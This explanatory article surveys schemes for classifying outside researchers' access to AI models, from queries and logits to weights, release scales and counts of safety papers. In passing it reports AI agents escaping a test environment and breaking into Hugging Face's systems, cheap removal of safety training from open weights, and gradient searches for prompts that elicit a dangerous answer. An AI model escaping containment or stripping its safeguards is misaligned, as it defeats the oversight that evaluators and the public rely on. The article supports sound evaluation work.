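# Taxonomies of model access for external AI research

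## What an outside researcher can be given access to

Model access covers what a person can do with an AI model and what they can find out about it. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model computes its outputs. Anyone with enough hardware can examine the internals of these open-weight models. Developers of closed models do not release the weights. Outsiders can use a closed model through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send prompts and collect replies. They need the developer's consent for any other access.

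The external researchers who ask for more access include academics, independent evaluators such as the nonprofit METR, commercial auditors, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Since 2022, researchers and policy bodies have drawn up schemes that classify the access these groups might get. A kind of access is one specific thing that a researcher may do or see, and each scheme groups these kinds into ordered access levels. The easiest way to understand the kinds is to follow a single prompt through a product.

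### From prompt to answer

Suppose someone types into a chat product: "Answer in one word. Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?" (It isn't. The mixture gives off toxic gas.)

A researcher's question passes through other software before it reaches the model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is that network plus the interface, safety filters and data connections around it. The system includes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software places ahead of the user's words. These instructions come from the developer or from a business that builds on the model, and might tell the model to be brief or to decline questions about chemistry. They can mislead a tester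 who doesn't know about them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that an evaluator who can read the system prompt may be able to tell whether a model lacks the ability to answer a dangerous question or has been instructed not to answer it.

The prompt then goes to an input filter, often a smaller model that classifies the prompt and blocks it if it looks harmful. A researcher might be allowed to switch the filter off, see its classifications, or test it by itself. Charnock and colleagues list these as separate kinds of access.

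Software cuts the text into tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) gives the example of "computation", which may become "com", "put" and "ation". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate values are called activations. Researchers who can read the activations can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect patterns that go with, say, a false answer. If they can overwrite the activations, they can set some to zero and see how the output changes.

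Real models have thousands of activations in each layer and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more. In a toy example with invented numbers, the last layer has two activations, 2 and 1, and the next token can only be "No", "Yes" or "Maybe". The final set of weights holds a pair of numbers for each token, (1, 0) for "No", (0, 1) for "Yes" and (0, 0) for "Maybe". Multiplying each weight by the corresponding activation and adding the two products gives the token's raw score, called its logit. The logits are 2 for "No", 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "Maybe".

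A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. They add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities. Halving T doubles every logit before the exponential, which widens the gaps between them.

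| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| "Yes" | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| "Maybe" | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. Temperature (T) is one of the sampling controls, the settings that determine how the draw works. The product gives the dangerous answer about one time in four at T = 1 and less than one time in eight at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so the dangerous answer never appears. The weights are identical in all three cases. A tester who asks once and reads "No" has learned very little about any of this, and would have to ask many times to estimate the 0.245.

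The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again to produce the next one. Many recent models generate reasoning in this way, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A product may show users only a summary of it. Charnock and colleagues argue that the raw chain of thought helps evaluators distinguish a refusal or a poor performance from a real limit of ability. A one-word "No" looks the same whether the reasoning before it mentions chloramine gas or a suspicion that the question is a test.

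Finally, an output filter checks the text and may withhold it. Users can find it hard to tell a withheld answer from a refusal by the model.

### What lies behind the answer

The toy's final layer has six weights, while a frontier model has billions. Anyone who holds a frontier model's weights can run, alter or copy the model without asking permission.

A gradient measures how a chosen score changes with small changes in the weights or in the numerical input. Suppose the score is the log-probability of "No" at T = 1, which is ln 0.665 = −0.408. Its gradient with respect to the logit of "No" is 1 − 0.665 = 0.335. For the other two logits, the gradient is minus their probabilities, −0.245 for "Yes" and −0.090 for "Maybe". The calculation then runs backwards through the model. The two weights for "No" multiply activations of 2 and 1, so their gradients are 0.335 × 2 = 0.670 and 0.335 × 1 = 0.335.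 A researcher playing the attacker would use the log-probability of "Yes" as the score and carry the calculation back to the input to find which changes in the prompt make the dangerous answer more likely, a search that is mostly trial and error without gradients.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further, using gradients to shift its weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. Shifting each of the toy model's six weights by a tenth of its gradient, without directly changing the activations, raises the probability of "No" from 0.665 to 0.722 and lowers that of "Yes" from 0.245 to 0.199. Evaluators often want to shift a model the other way, towards harmful answers. If a little of this training brings out a skill that the model had seemed to lack, the model probably already had the skill, and a user with fine-tuning access could bring it out too.

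A developer can give evaluators access to a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. According to Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, this gives evaluators a better estimate of the most the model can do, and comparing it with the public version shows how well the safeguards work.

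A training snapshot, or checkpoint, is a copy of the model saved during training. Bucknall and Trager value snapshots for studying how abilities develop. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a more pressing reason to look at models early. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until recently, Apollo writes, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this conclusion because it is working to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the developer, but its point about timing holds regardless.

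Researchers can also be given access to the training data, the text and other material from which the model learned. This access can range from a few summary facts, to a limited number of queries to check whether the data includes a given passage, to the whole dataset. In the bleach example, the data might show whether the 0.245 for "Yes" comes from bad household advice on a web page. Bucknall and colleagues give the real example of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that could draw a unicorn by writing code for a graphics package called TikZ. This is less impressive if the training data contained many such drawings, as it may have.

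### A simple ladder

An obvious first ranking orders seven kinds of access from shallow to deep: queries, logits, activations, gradients, fine-tuning, weights, and training data. The following describes what each would show about the one step in the example.

| Kind of access | What the researcher can do | What it shows of the example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts and read replies | One word, most often "No" |
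| Logits | Read the raw scores of possible next tokens | 2, 1 and 0, and so the probabilities at any temperature |
| Activations | Read the values computed inside the model | The last layer's 2 and 1, and the values in earlier layers |
| Gradients | Compute how a chosen score responds to small changes | 0.335, −0.245 and −0.090 at the logits, with "No" as the score |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | "No" rising to 0.722 after one small update |
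| Weights | Hold the learned numbers | (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the weights of every earlier layer |
| Training data | Inspect what the model learned from | Whatever the data contained about bleach and ammonia |

Some APIs return log-probabilities instead of logits, often for only the few most likely tokens. In the example, the log-probabilities at T = 1 would be −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408.

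*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) bases its experiments on the lower part of such a ladder. Its simulated auditor starts with the model's output, then gains the logits or log-probabilities, then the hidden layers one at a time from last to first, keeping all earlier access. The order of the steps above these is still guesswork. Training data is a different kind of thing from the six steps below it, and the ladder leaves out system prompts, filters, snapshots and the chain of thought.

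Most writers on the subject use a coarser vocabulary, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take from security and software testing:

- Black-box access: sending inputs and observing outputs only.
- Grey-box access: partial access to a model's internals, though schemes differ on what counts.
- White-box access: full access to a model's internals, including weights, activations and gradients.

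Casper and colleagues add a term of their own, outside-the-box access, for information about development and deployment such as training data, code and documents.

### Why grade access at all

The developer of a closed model decides what access outsiders get. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach was done by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Although the researchers worked on site, they could not query the main model involved, and querying is the most basic form of access.

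Loose descriptions make such arrangements hard to compare. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of employee-level access. Nobody can settle such a dispute cleanly without a list of what an employee may see. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards yet for evaluators' access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in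 practice, which is partly why Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy.

Developers have reasons to withhold access, some better than others, and Bucknall and colleagues (2025) review them item by item. They report that the weights of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief who copied them would have the product. Details of architecture and training would help competitors get more out of the same hardware. Datasets may contain personal information. A company may also keep datasets closed to protect itself from copyright claims, and an auditor might well want to examine data withheld for that reason.

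Even logits reveal something about a model's internals. In the toy model, every list of three logits is computed from two activations, so the lists vary in only two independent directions, however many prompts a researcher sends. The researcher can count these directions to find the width of the layer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) reports that the same method works on real models, but that it is unclear how much of a practical threat this poses.

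The other worry is misuse. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, but they consider such risks manageable with safeguards that other industries already use. Limiting outsiders to queries does not remove the risk, since Reuel and colleagues point out that outsiders can train an imitation of a model on its replies and use it to work out attacks on the original. Every level of access therefore carries some risk, but a graded scheme at least lets developers and researchers negotiate particular permissions and the safeguards for each.

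Readers of the results also need the grading, because Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access and methods the auditors used. For the bleach question, three honest testers could report that the model gives the dangerous answer a quarter of the time, about a ninth of the time, or never, only because they used different temperature settings, which one or more of them might not have known. Bucknall and Trager describe a published case in which a researcher with little information about a model's training assumed that it had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of fine-tuning that rewards the answers people prefer, and explained the model's behaviour on that basis. After publication, several credible sources told the researcher that the model had never had such training, which invalidated the explanations.

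## Scales that rank how a model is released

The earliest schemes for classifying access deal with releases, meaning what a developer offers to the public or to approved customers. They aren't designed around outside researchers, who get whatever the release includes.

### Structured access

In 2019, researchers at Microsoft published a chatbot model called DialoGPT but left out the code that gets text out of the model, because they worried the text would be offensive. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses the case to show the trouble with controlling a model by choosing which files to publish. Without the missing code, people couldn't generate even harmless text, but anyone who found a substitute online could use the model without restriction.

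Shevlane's alternative starts from the fact that a model is both a file people can copy and a tool people can use, so a developer can let people use it without giving them the file. Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. It aims to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and to prevent users from getting around the restrictions by modifying the system or building their own copy.

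An interface lets a developer try to prevent harm through what Shevlane calls use controls. Some are part of the software, such as a filter on the output, and others are procedural. A developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want a diagnosis tool. OpenAI used procedural controls for GPT-3, a language model offered through an API from 2020. It treated extracting keywords as generally safe, banned spam, and decided case by case whether to allow uses such as writing social media posts. The model ran on hardware OpenAI controlled, so the company could watch for violations, block offenders and change the rules later.

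These controls fail if users can get the files. Someone with the weights can train a safeguard away, and someone with the training code and data can rebuild the model without it. An interface helps prevent this by keeping the files out of users' hands. It protects less well against users who train an imitation on the model's replies, though Shevlane suggests that quotas on queries would help. Developers can also put locks on software that runs on the user's hardware, but he calls this an uphill struggle.

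The release of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, fails Shevlane's test. OpenAI at first published only the smaller versions, which it believed would write less convincing fake news. Shevlane classes this as selective disclosure because those versions were also less capable overall and people could modify them freely.

His definition separates structured access from other arrangements but doesn't rank the forms it can take. It covers both an API that only returns text and one that lets approved researchers fine-tune the model or examine its internals. He also considers the objection that structured access leaves power with developers. He replies that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say over how others use it, so power would spread only if governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. That seems right, but his case then depends on rules that are still vague,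 such as the European code's requirement of "appropriate" access.

### Solaiman's six levels

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) ranks the options for releasing a model in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. She based the levels on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022, and placed each system according to its original release. She argues that, in general, more open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their risks are harder to control.

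Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system, and outsiders may not know it exists. Her examples are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. Outsiders can only study what the company publishes about such systems, and companies can pick flattering samples. If a company publishes only pictures of animals and human silhouettes, for instance, researchers can learn little about bias in how the system depicts people. Full closure makes misuse easier to control but leaves all the research to the developer.

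In a gradual or staged release, the developer releases a system in steps over a planned period and uses the intervals to monitor misuse and study possible harms. An outsider's access depends on the step. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. The developer gains time for safety work but may lose control of the schedule. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

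With hosted access, the developer runs the model on its own servers and the public uses it through a simple interface. Solaiman's example is Midjourney, an image generator that people use through a website or a bot on the chat service Discord. They can enter prompts and look at the results, but not much else. The interface limits what researchers can do, but it lets people from many backgrounds try the model, which also makes misuse easier.

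Cloud-based or API access lets outsiders query the model from their own programs, and some APIs also allow fine-tuning. Solaiman's example is the original release of GPT-3, which allowed only queries. Outsiders still worked out the sizes of the GPT-3 models with a testing tool from EleutherAI, an open research collective. Solaiman considers this level a good fit for structured access because the developer can track what researchers do and limit how fast they query, but researchers can only use the functions the developer provides.

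At the downloadable level, outsiders get the model's weights but not every other component. Solaiman cites Meta's language model OPT-175B as an example. Researchers with powerful enough hardware can run, examine and retrain such a model, which allows much stronger research. Other users can remove its safety controls, and the developer is unlikely to notice.

A fully open system comes with all its components, including the training data. Solaiman's examples include BLOOM, a multilingual language model that more than 1,000 researchers built in the open. Outsiders can look in the data for the source of a behaviour, or try to reproduce the system. Openness also helps people who want to build something dangerous, and controls are hard to enforce.

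At the hosted, API and downloadable levels, the developer can also either open access to the public or limit it to selected people, which Solaiman calls gating. Gating works poorly for downloads because an approved user can pass the weights on, but Solaiman still thinks it creates a useful barrier.

### Do the levels form one scale?

The five levels other than staged release seem reasonably ranked: no access, prompting by hand, prompting by program, access to the weights, and access to everything. Staged release doesn't fit because it is a schedule. Partway through GPT-2's nine-month release, the public could download the smaller versions but not the largest. Solaiman's scale puts the whole release at the second level, below hosted access, even though people who had downloaded a smaller version could do far more with it than Midjourney's users could do with its hosted model. She notes that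 GPT-2 might count as downloadable today, so its level also depends on the date.

The other levels measure two different things, the interface and the components that outsiders receive.

| Level | When outsiders get access | How they use the model | Components they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Never | They can't | None |
| Gradual or staged | In planned steps | Depends on the step | Depends on the step |
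| Hosted | Not specified | Website, app or bot | None |
| Cloud-based or API | Not specified | Their own programs | None |
| Downloadable | Not specified | Hardware they control | Weights, but not everything |
| Fully open | Not specified | Hardware they control | All |

A developer can change one column without changing the others. If it published a model's training data but offered the model only through an API, the release would not fit properly anywhere on the scale. It would give outsiders more than other API releases do, including training data that many downloadable models lack. For example, the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records no information on the model's training data.

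Its successor went through several levels in a month. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral opened an API preview on October 6, 2026, promised the weights by the end of the month, and published them on October 29. The release counts as API access on the first date and downloadable on the second. It might also count as staged, since the company announced the steps in advance, though Solaiman's definition assumes that the developer uses the interval to reduce risk. Selected partners, such as the security firm Orange Cyberdefense, also get a specialised variant, so even a model with public weights can have a restricted version that most researchers never see.

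The scale also misses differences between versions of one model at the same level. On September 1, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. On Solaiman's scale, the two differ only in gating, because Anthropic hosts both. The difference is much larger for a researcher, who may be measuring the safeguards instead of the model's knowledge when testing Fable 5.1 on virology.

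The previous pair, from June 2026, made this problem worse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 routed certain biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. A tester who didn't know this could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

Even the name "Mythos 5.1" is too imprecise to identify what a tester has. Anthropic describes the model in one passage as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. Anthropic also mentions a helpful-only version from the training process, and it gave some external evaluators versions without harmlessness training. None of these differences would change the model's level on the scale.

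### Aspects, styles and groups

In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) replace the single scale with three questions. The first is what part of the model, or what information about it, the developer shares. This "model aspect" might be the weights, the outputs or the training data. The second is the "access style", or what people may do with it, such as sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning or modifying. The third is which "access groups" get this permission, from the developer's own staff to the general public. Kembery et al. warn that a "spectrum of access" can suggest that each step adds a similar amount of usefulness, or that a step means the same thing for every kind of work.

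This solves most of the problems with the 2026 examples. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 involve the same aspect, with different restrictions for different groups. Mistral Large 4 began with one style and gained a second one three weeks later.

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) give developers a matrix for deciding who gets which style of access. The rows are governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. The columns are a chat interface, an API for sampling, an API for fine-tuning, and downloadable weights. For each of the 16 cells, the developer judges whether there is strong evidence that access would be safe and highly beneficial, whether the question needs more research, or whether the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. Kembery and Reed call the full set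 of styles that a developer grants to all groups an access regime. They want companies to publish their decision procedure and to commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access. They urge special caution about downloadable weights, which a company can't take back after release.

A six-level scale leaves out most of the ways a developer can combine access levels across groups. If each column of the matrix includes everything to its left, each group has one of five levels, ranging from no access at all to having the weights, and four groups allow $5^4 = 625$ regimes. If the developer also never gives a group more access than the group in the row above it, $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ regimes remain.

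Many of these regimes can't be ranked against each other by openness. Suppose one developer gives its weights to government institutes and a chat interface to the other three groups, while another gives all four groups a fine-tuning API. Government institutes get more access from the first developer, and the other groups get more from the second. Ranking the two regimes requires a judgment about whose access matters more, which the matrix doesn't include.

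The judgments in the cells are also hard to make. Kembery and Reed use hypothetical values in their example and acknowledge that evidence on the risks and benefits of different regimes is generally lacking. The styles may also overlap. Kembery and colleagues point out that access to one component can reveal information about another, as when a researcher uses logits to find the width of a model's layer.

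### Release and usable access

Permission to use a component doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, distinguish between the availability of a component, which is what the 2023 scale describes, and its accessibility. They divide accessibility into three parts:

- Resourcing is the hardware and money that people need. The authors estimate, for instance, that the processors to run Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B would cost at least $200,000.
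- Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, tools, the ability to fine-tune, and the skill that all of this demands.
- Utility is what people can get out of the system once it runs, including its languages, its input types and the length of text it can handle.

They applied this to two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's V3, and two closed models, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that led a public ranking in early 2025. Users could fine-tune all four and reach them through APIs offered by the developers or other companies. Only the closed models accepted images, and only GPT-4's list of languages included Welsh. A researcher who wanted to test safeguards in Welsh, or attacks hidden in pictures, might therefore have learned more from GPT-4's API than from the weights of either open model.

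The revision corrects the assumption that a more open release always gives people more they can use. It also complicates the trade-off between openness and risk, because a good interface can help an unskilled attacker more than weights the attacker can't run. However, Solaiman and colleagues don't produce a new ranking. They list the benefits and risks of each variable without weighing, say, cheap hardware against better documentation. They also say that the right depth of access for researchers depends on the research, and that matching kinds of research to levels of access needs more work.

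### Matching access to capability

None of these schemes has a fixed rule for how open a given model should be. Solaiman did observe a pattern: language models with fewer than six billion parameters, or learned numbers, tended to be open, and more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. Mistral Large 4, with about a trillion parameters and public weights, shows that companies don't have to follow it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulators to turn something like this pattern into a rule. They propose three tiers:

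| Tier | Capability | Who may use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Deliberately limited | Anyone, even anonymously | Public |
| AI for Exploration | Substantial, but below the frontier | Researchers, developers and businesses, with stricter checks as capability rises | Public or restricted |
| Full-Scale Frontier AI | At or near the frontier | Vetted organisations, with records of their use | Not public |

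A regulator would give each system four tier ratings, for its capability ($T_C$), its autonomy ($T_A$), the stakes of the field in which it operates ($T_D$), and its declared use and safety record ($T_S$). The highest rating decides:

$$T = \max\{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S\}$$

A simple homework assistant that rates 1 for capability, field and use might rate 3 for autonomy if it could also run unattended for long periods and make purchases for the student. Its highest rating would then be 3, so it would fall under the rules for frontier systems. Using the highest rating is cautious, but it puts very different dangers in the same tier.

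Toh and Jain mainly argue that a developer can't monitor, correct or withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so a safety test of the original is weak evidence about the modified versions that follow. They cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. This is good evidence that safeguards on published weights are easy to remove, but it doesn't show that the three tiers would work. Toh and Jain haven't tested the tiers, and they concede that weights leak, that some developers will publish regardless, and that restrictions concentrate capability among fewer people.

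Toh and Jain's model makes capability an explicit part of the decision, whereas the release scales leave it to the developer. But the model again reduces access to a single number, $X$, which runs from 0 for no access to 1 for anonymous downloads. They don't say whether a fine-tuning API for ten laboratories would score higher or lower than a chat interface for a million people. The limit on $X$ falls as capability, autonomy or the stakes rise, and rises with demonstrated safety. They give no numbers for these effects, so a regulator can't use the formula to decide whether to widen or narrow access when a new AI model is both more capable and better protected than the last one.

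Toh and Jain also treat structured access for outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) as a separate class outside the ranking. Both upper tiers must provide this access, but Toh and Jain don't specify what it should include.

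## A list of what researchers do with models

To fill that gap, a regulator could start with what researchers already do. Bucknall and Trager tried to identify the minimum access that safety researchers need and whether a developer could provide it through an API. In October 2023 they published a list of 19 kinds of access in five categories. The first four categories are sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, and modifying those internals while it runs. The fifth, "meta", covers which versions of the model researchers get and what they can find out about how the developer made it.

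Some entries use terms that did not appear in the bleach example. A loss function is a score that a model is trained to reduce. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model makes from a token. Each layer reads this list and adds to it, and the running result is called the residual stream. Attention lets the model use other tokens in the text when it processes a given token. The examples in the table are studies that Bucknall and Trager cite for each entry.

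| Entry | What the researcher can do | Example of research |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Basic sampling | Send prompts automatically and read the output | Finding made-up words that get image generators to draw particular things |
| A.2 Logits and probabilities | See how likely the model considers each next token | Comparing people with models at predicting the next token |
| A.3 Sampling algorithms | Choose how the software draws tokens, and adjust the settings | Having models write critiques that help people judge answers |
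| B.1 Supervised fine-tuning | Train the model on examples | Training a model on answers paired with feedback in words |
| B.2 Custom-loss fine-tuning | Supply the loss function, or freeze parts of the model during training | Training a model to estimate whether it knows an answer |
| B.3 Reinforcement learning | Train the model to earn a reward | Testing whether such training makes a model less willing to be shut down |
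| C.1 Inspecting parameters | Read the weights | Tracing how an image model's weights combine to detect curves |
| C.2 Inspecting activations and attention | Read these values for a given input | Working out how language models with at most two layers process text |
| C.3 Inspecting gradients | See how the loss would respond to changes in the weights | Estimating which parts of a model matter without testing each one |
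| C.4 Inspecting embeddings and residual stream | Read what passes between layers | Searching a network for representations that differ sharply from the rest |
| C.5 Custom inspection | Run their own calculations on internal values | Training a probe to separate true statements from false ones |
| D.1 Modifying parameters | Change the weights | Testing an explanation of a model by disrupting the parts it treats as irrelevant |
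| D.2 Modifying activations and attention | Overwrite these values during a run | Suppressing or amplifying the activations linked to a fact |
| D.3 Modifying embeddings and residual stream | Overwrite what passes between layers | Testing whether some directions in the residual stream have a special role |
| D.4 Custom modification | Transform internal values with their own code | Locating a fact inside a model and rewriting it |
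| E.1 Training data | Inspect the data, or learn about it | Studying what happens when training text repeats many times |
| E.2 Training snapshots | Use copies of the model from different stages of training | Finding when a model learns to continue patterns in its prompt |
| E.3 Model families | Compare related models that differ in, say, size or fine-tuning | Testing whether larger models are better at avoiding biased answers on request |
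| E.4 Model information | Learn the model's architecture, size or training procedure | Building tiny models to see how they pack in more concepts than they have activations |

The bleach question helps explain why inspecting and modifying are separate categories. A researcher who inspects the activations might notice that some change when "water" replaces "ammonia" in the prompt, but that doesn't prove the model uses them to answer. To find out, the researcher can run the model on the question about water, copy those activations, and paste them into a run on the question about ammonia. If the answer changes from "No" to "Yes", the copied activations carried information that affected the answer. Path patching, one of the techniques that Bucknall and Trager mention under D.2, works this way.

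The list sorts these operations without ranking them. E.4 comes last, but a developer could partly provide it by publishing the number of parameters, while C.1 means handing over the weights. Many entries are broad. E.1 covers everything from a yes-or-no query about the training data to the whole dataset. Under A.2, a researcher might see the probability of one chosen token, of each token in the reply, or of the few most likely tokens at each position. A researcher could also be allowed to modify a value without being allowed to see it. Charnock and colleagues later cited the list but put logits, activations, gradients and custom-loss fine-tuning into a single level, so their scheme omits distinctions that matter to a researcher who needs only one of the four.

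Bucknall and Trager wrote the list for transformers, the standard design for language models, and warn that it only partly applies to other systems. Even for transformers, it has no entry for system prompts, safety filters or the raw chain of thought. A helpful-only model does fit under E.3, since a model family can include versions with different fine-tuning. The entry for gradients mentions only gradients with respect to the weights, but someone searching for a prompt that brings out the dangerous "Yes" needs gradients with respect to the input.

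### What 66 safety papers used

Bucknall and Trager then tallied the kinds of access that safety researchers had used. In the first week of April 2023, they collected safety papers that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture had published since 2020. They added papers that cited these and filtered everything by hand, which left 30 papers from the first search and 36 from the citations.

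The papers fall into four areas. Alignment research tries to make models behave as their users want, and evaluation research measures what models can do and how safe they are. Interpretability research tries to explain how models work inside. Robustness research tries to make models cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs. In the table, "internal" means that the researchers or their organisation had built the model.

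| Group of papers | Internal | Open | API | Mixture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| Robustness | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| **All areas** | **32** | **22** | **6** | **6** | **66** |
| Company or lab | 26 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 37 |
| Academia | 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| Collaboration of the two | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
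| Independent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only six papers relied entirely on an API. Five of the six were evaluations, and academics wrote five of the six. None of the 44 papers on alignment and interpretability relied on an API alone. Lab researchers mostly studied models their own organisations had built, while academics did so in only one of 18 papers.

Almost all the papers sampled from a model, and almost three quarters of the alignment papers fine-tuned one. Interpretability papers did most of the inspecting and modifying, and they worked with activations slightly more often than with other internals. Robustness papers often used logits and supervised fine-tuning. Alignment and evaluation papers often used model families.

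The count measures use rather than need, so it partly reflects what developers allowed. A lab researcher who only prompts the company's own model still counts under "internal". An academic with only API access can't be counted as a user of gradients, even if gradients would have helped their research.

The sample also leans towards the interests of large labs, since every paper either came from one of the five organisations or cited one that did. Bucknall and Trager excluded work that they considered social or political science, so the count is of little use for understanding researchers who study a product's effects on its users. Only seven papers cover robustness, so a single paper shifts that area's percentages by 14 points. The newest papers date from a few weeks after GPT-4's release, more than three and a half years ago.

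### Later counts

Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise for safety papers. The closest study, *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), covers research of every kind. It looked at highly cited papers that named one of eight open-weight model families in the title or abstract. It found 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 (242 after removing duplicates) that used models in ways that required the weights. Many papers used them in several such ways.

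| Use of the weights | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% |
| Examining internals | 27% |
| Compressing the model | 27% |
| Other modifications | 16% |
| Continued training on large, general datasets | 8% |
| Combining models | 8% |
| Testing hardware | 1% |

For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, both closed models. All of them prompted the models and none fine-tuned them, so the team searched separately and found eight papers that had fine-tuned OpenAI's older models through its API. Most of the open-model research that involved fine-tuning or examination couldn't have been done through that API, because it needed other techniques or more data than the API accepted. In one safety study, for example, researchers found several layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that mattered for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to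 get around a model's safeguards), then edited those layers to strengthen the defence.

Miller and colleagues' findings show that Bucknall and Trager's list is too short to cover research in general. The list has no separate entries for compressing a model, merging it with another or measuring its speed on a phone, though anyone who has the weights can do all three. The findings can't show what share of research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompted open models.

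*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) analysed 21 million scientific articles published up to June 2026. Among papers that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one in 2026, and Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek accounted for the recent growth in open-weight use. More than half of these papers still used closed models, even though good open ones were available. *Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about models, covers papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It has almost no findings on closed models from interventions, which are experiments where researchers change something and observe the effect. That fits the 2023 count, in which the work on internals used internal or open models. Neither study isolates safety research or records access for each entry.

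### What researchers said they lacked

Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers, most of them for about half an hour, to learn about abandoned projects, which a count of published papers can't include. Five were senior researchers, five were doctoral students and two were junior researchers. Six worked on alignment, four on evaluation, two on interpretability and none on robustness. Six worked at universities, four worked at companies, and two were academics on sabbatical at companies.

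Seven of the researchers, all primarily academics, said that access strongly affected which projects they took on. One wanted to compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI's API offered only supervised fine-tuning. Another needed to fine-tune a model to see how its behaviour changed, but had no practical way to do so. The largest open models didn't solve the problem because fine-tuning them was too costly and complicated.

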